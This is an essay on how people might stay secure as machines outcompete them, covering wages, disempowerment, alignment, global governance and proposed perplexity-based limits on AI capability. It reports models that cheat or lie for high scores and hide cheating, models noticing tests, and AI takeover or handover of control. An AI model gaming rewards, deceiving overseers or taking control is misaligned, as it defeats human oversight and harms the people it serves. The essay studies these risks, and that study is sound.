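A stands for technology, L for labour, K for capital such as factories, and W for land or anything else that investment can't increase. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Wages are proportional to output per worker, and an AI that can replace a person counts as a worker. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI increases labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 94 per cent. If capital grows a thousandfold as well, wages fall only by half, because land is the only thing holding back production. Doubling the productivity of technology would then restore them to their original level.

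Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for years, but it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers who earned too little starved and left fewer people competing for work. Machines that need less than a person does could replace those workers and keep wages down. Barnett's personal guess is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His argument supports the direction of the long-run change much better than these dates.

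Smith's view is closer to Barnett's than their titles suggest. Cars replaced horses partly because stables took up urban land that had become more valuable for other uses, and Smith accepts that AI could similarly displace people by making energy unaffordable. He says it may even make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called this the real economic danger and recommended limits on data centres. He differs from Barnett mainly in expecting governments to step in.

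*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that automation makes land more expensive exactly when it reduces total spending on automated goods. Suppose a town spends $40 million a year on these goods and $60 million on land. If the goods become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend only $20 million on them and have $80 million left to bid for land, so they have more possessions but pay higher rents. If they buy 12 times as many, they spend $48 million on the goods and have only $52 million left for land.

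People can also pay for food and rent with income other than wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be much better off after full automation, even if wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. But they are right that low wages don't necessarily make people poor. The outcome depends heavily on who owns the machines, and Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become increasingly unequal.

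### Institutions that no longer need people

People who lose their wages could also lose influence over institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't work without humans. Companies make coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to some of their demands, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders.

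If AI does this work, there is less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and often ignore them. A government that taxes AI companies and uses automated police could be in a similar position, with even less reason to fear a revolt. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with them, but AIs could also keep spreading such ideologies after their followers are gone.

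Machines could displace humans even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. As Buterin feared, companies that kept human managers would lose out to competitors, and countries that kept human generals might too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related problem among employers. Suppose there are ten companies, and each saves $5 million by replacing its staff. Each company's sacked workers then spend $10 million less, spread evenly over all ten companies. A company that automates alone gains $4 million, because it loses only $1 million in sales. If all ten automate, each saves $5 million but loses $10 million in sales. With more competitors, each company bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs, so it has a stronger reason to automate.

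Kulveit and colleagues argue that each time the government steps in to fix a failure like this one, as people would normally expect, society relies more on institutions that are under the same pressure. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but control a shrinking part of what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to get food, or live like cattle on an industrial farm, in a system they can neither understand nor influence. The relative case is much easier to believe, because it requires only that machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions. The absolute case also requires that people's remaining wealth,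 votes and laws all stop protecting them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which machines displace humans assume uninterrupted AI progress. This objection is fair if the scenarios are treated as forecasts, because mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI or leave companies with too few customers to pay for more of it. The objection is weaker against a warning about what would happen if progress continued, and so far it has continued very quickly.

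The historical record is also more mixed than the oil states suggest. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, although they no longer need most pensioners' labour. These cases show that laws and voting habits can protect people who aren't economically useful. They are not a full test, though, because no country has yet run without needing most of its people, and Norway still needs workers and police officers. Younger voters also support pensions partly because they expect to retire.

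### What the displacement claim needs

The losses that the claim describes need different assumptions:

| What people would lose | What must be true besides greater machine capacity |
|---|---|
| Livelihood | Machines do nearly all paid work for less than people can live on, and most people have no other adequate income |
| Control | Machines or their owners can act without human cooperation, and laws or voters no longer restrain them |
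| Existence | Machines keep growing until they need the land or energy that keeps people alive, and nobody stops them |

The assumption about cheap machines seems the most likely to hold, at least for work done on a computer. The assumptions about income, law and land depend on choices people haven't yet made, so nobody can predict from chip speed whether they will hold. People could also lose control without losing their livelihood, as in relative disempowerment.

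Displacement doesn't require a large gap in capacity. If a machine only as capable as a person cost 50 cents an hour to run, it would cap wages at 50 cents an hour. Enhancement would help only a little, because someone who became twice as productive could earn no more than a dollar an hour. In the earlier example, where one machine-hour replaces 100 human hours, the same enhancement would raise the wage from one cent to two.

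## Could people stay secure without matching machines?

A person whose labour is worth one cent an hour can still live well if they own some of the machines that lowered its value. Developers could also build machines that look after people, or a world authority could stop machines from competing with them. These arrangements don't require enhancement, but each has to keep working for as long as machines have greater capacity than people, which may be forever.

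### Living on what machines earn

Household wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion, or about $60,000 a person. If everyone had an equal share and it earned 5 per cent a year after inflation, each person would receive $3,000 a year. If machines made the world ten times richer, an equal share would pay $30,000, enough to live on comfortably at today's prices. But wealth is very unevenly distributed, and people who depend entirely on wages usually own the least. They would need to acquire assets before their wages collapsed, or receive them from a government.

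Alaska has tried this on a small scale. It invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to about $1,000 because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Alaskans could at least vote for candidates who promised a bigger dividend, but people would have less leverage over a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

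Property rights also have to last a long time. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a revolution, a fraud or a change in the law would wipe out people's holdings, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping them for a century. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping them for 1,000 years, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and hardly any legal system has been that stable.

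Even secure owners could run short of land. In the earlier example, where machine-run businesses doubled every year and human-owned ones every two years, human wealth still grew a thousandfold in 20 years. But total wealth grew about 500,000-fold. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, people could afford only about a five-hundredth as much land as before. People who already had enough land to feed themselves could refuse to sell, so a small farm might protect its owner better than a large portfolio of shares.

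### Machines that look after people

Owners also need machines they can trust. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguished two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone sets it, but an AI with only this kind might help its owner defraud the neighbours. Value alignment goes beyond following instructions and concerns the AI's own values. Without goal alignment as well, such an AI might ignore its owner's instructions in favour of its own judgment.

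Developers can't yet reliably produce either. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

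Good behaviour also has to carry over from each model to its successor. If there are two new models a year and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing it, the chance that it lasts 50 years is 37 per cent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that well-behaved AIs can monitor the others and stay far enough ahead that none of them can endanger the world. The blogger thezvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

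Machines could serve people's interests and still take away their say in how the world is run. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. Critics call support for such a transfer of power "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, which was her own impression soon after she moved to San Francisco.

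Company leaders publicly reject handing control of society to AI. Amodei called government by AI a terrible idea and said that the case against autocracy applies to it word for word. Williams doubts him, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more favourable to a handover. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also wrote that nobody should accept a handover, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But thezvi argues that the companies have no stable alternative except not building superintelligent AI. A handover is much riskier than keeping control and making mistakes, because people who discovered a flaw in the AI's values might be unable to correct it.

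### One authority over everyone

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. An AI that governed the whole world would be one example, as would a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a set of global rules with reliable enforcement.

A singleton, or single global authority, could protect people because much of the pressure to replace them comes from competition between companies and between countries. It could reserve land for people, limit how many copies of an AI anyone may run, or tax machines everywhere so that owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving them abroad.

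Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require finding every serious violation. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. One reason it gave was that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year. If a forbidden system costs $1 billion now and the price halves annually, it will cost about $1 million in ten years. Inspectors who started with a few dozen companies to watch would then have to watch anyone who could spend $1 million.

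The authority would also have to remain good. Citizens of a badly run country can sometimes flee or get help from abroad, but under a singleton there would be no other country to flee to or get help from. If the singleton could prevent all threats to its power, it could also prevent a justified rebellion.

Governments are far from such an arrangement. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing the race could make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

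The US may have more room to slow down than this fear suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. This supports a temporary slowdown by one country, but lasting restraint would still need China's agreement, because a country that kept improving would eventually take the lead.

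### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a narrower kind of restraint on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

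The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". This would make enhancement much more useful, because the limits would hold machines back until people caught up, and people would no longer have to keep up with machines that double in capacity every year. But nobody has said how large the permitted difference should be. Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

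OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive correct tokens. The values of −log₂ p are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Shannon's guessing game measured the same thing with human players.

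Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, or loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's scores on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which with natural logarithms are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. A model at about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

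Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable with almost no change in loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general index of capabilities:

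| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives any token containing Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

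The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") reports some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at noticing tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

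He would combine several measures, including capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than a single number but would give companies more to argue about. He also favours auditors inside the companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help, partly because companies could add to it later. Their main worry is that if researchers kept finding better training methods during the limit, a company that broke it could quickly return close to the original trend. A temporary limit therefore gives time for safety work, but people who relied on it for their security would need it to be permanent.

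Perplexity also has no useful human reference point, because language models were already better than people at guessing the next token by GPT-3, when they were worse at most other things. Deciding how far AI may exceed people would require tests that both can take, such as running a project or spotting a deception.

A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would also become outdated as methods improve. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal, gives example caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The cap on running a model is about 100,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. The training cap would have stopped few of Anthropic's recent models, since Faisal reports that the company trained most of those released in 2026 with less than a tenth as many operations.

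### Could humans and AI become one organism?

With limits, people and machines remain separate rivals. In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether the two could instead become a single evolutionary individual. They drew on the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes merged, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* One microbe's descendants are mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can't live outside it.

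A human and an AI would form such an individual only if the pair varied, reproduced and passed on its organisation, so that natural selection could act on it. Daily use of AI, or even a brain implant, would not be enough. A woman and her phone don't qualify, because her children don't inherit what the phone has learned.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests supplying the missing inheritance simply by copying the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to a device assigned to their child. If some families' algorithms are better at keeping children healthy, more of those children will grow up and have children of their own, who will receive copies of the algorithms. Selection would then favour successful combinations of people and software.

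*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares this with two other routes. In one, AIs form their own evolving lineages and enter into partnerships with humans. In the other, a central AI never reproduces but changes which human groups flourish, influencing human evolution without becoming part of a new individual. Today's chatbots best fit the second route because companies retrain them centrally. Central retraining is a serious obstacle to Rainey's family assistants. If a company replaced every assistant with the same new version overnight, it would erase the differences between families that selection acts on.

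Biologists call a merger of unrelated partners "egalitarian", but the partners need not end up equal. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, while their free-living relatives have more than a thousand. According to the researchers' press release on idw, a German science news service, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable organisation. That stability benefits the whole, but it may do little to make up for the autonomy a part has lost.

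People would be partners if they and the AI needed each other equally, and if people could leave or choose a different AI. If people could no longer raise children without the AI, but it could manage with any humans or none, they would be a dependent part. Selection could then favour people who were content never to be without it. People could become dependent gradually, because each family might gain by relying on its assistant a little more.

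All this would take many human generations, and AI could displace people long before then. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* also argues that human societies may go through major transitions without producing new evolutionary individuals. Rainey and Hochberg's question is most useful as a warning that people could survive without being secure, as mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years without controlling where the cell goes.

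### Is more capacity worth having?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in his 2010 book *Humanity's End* that people should reject radical enhancement, by which he means raising important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He accepts more moderate improvements. In his view, being human makes some experiences valuable to people, and a radically enhanced person might stop caring about them. For example, a mother who thought a thousand times faster might find talking to her son unbearably slow, and so lose something she had good reason to keep.

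One could object that adults stop caring about the games they loved at five, and few of them regret growing up. Agar could reply that growing up leads to a life they share with other adults, while radical enhancement would take people away from everyone they know. He also considers uploading a bad bet. If software can't be conscious, someone who uploads loses everything, while someone who declines still has a human life that medicine may improve. These are reasons not to want to match machines, but they don't show that people who refuse enhancement will be safe.

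In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) accepts that AI may surpass people on almost every measure but argues that people should still lead. He says the central nervous system lets people feel pain, fear and love in their bodies, so they understand what their actions do to others. He compares an AI that imitates empathy to a psychopath, who may behave kindly until kindness stops being useful.

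The comparison is a fair warning against trusting an AI because it sounds caring. It doesn't establish that feelings make people good leaders, since people with normal nervous systems have started wars and run slave plantations. A central nervous system isn't enough to qualify a creature to lead, since mice have one too. Stewart says that engineers can't manufacture or simulate a nervous system, but supporters of brain emulation dispute this, and he would need to show why a detailed simulation of the body and brain must fail. Even if he is right about who deserves to lead, a machine with no feelings could still take control.

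Successionists draw the opposite conclusion, that more capable minds should inherit the future. Moravec was close to this view when he described machines as humanity's children. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. The best case for the view starts from things people already value, such as knowledge, creativity and happiness. If machines could have far more of these, it might seem prejudiced to prefer a human future because humans are biological.

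But capacity doesn't guarantee any of those things, except perhaps knowledge. A data centre could process more information than all of humanity and experience nothing. If machines do turn out to have rich and happy lives, that is a reason to treat them well and perhaps to create more of them. But it doesn't entitle them to what people already have, just as a brilliant woman isn't entitled to her less intelligent neighbour's house.

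Some successionists also argue that because machines will win, people should welcome their victory. The employee Teslo met made a similar prediction without welcoming the outcome, which isn't a contradiction. Evidence about speed, cost or competition can support the prediction, but it can't show that the outcome would be good.

Even someone who wants machines to inherit the future has reason to wait. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, so a century spent finding out whether machines are conscious would take only a ten-millionth of that time. If people handed over the world before finding out, there might eventually be no people left, only machines that feel nothing.
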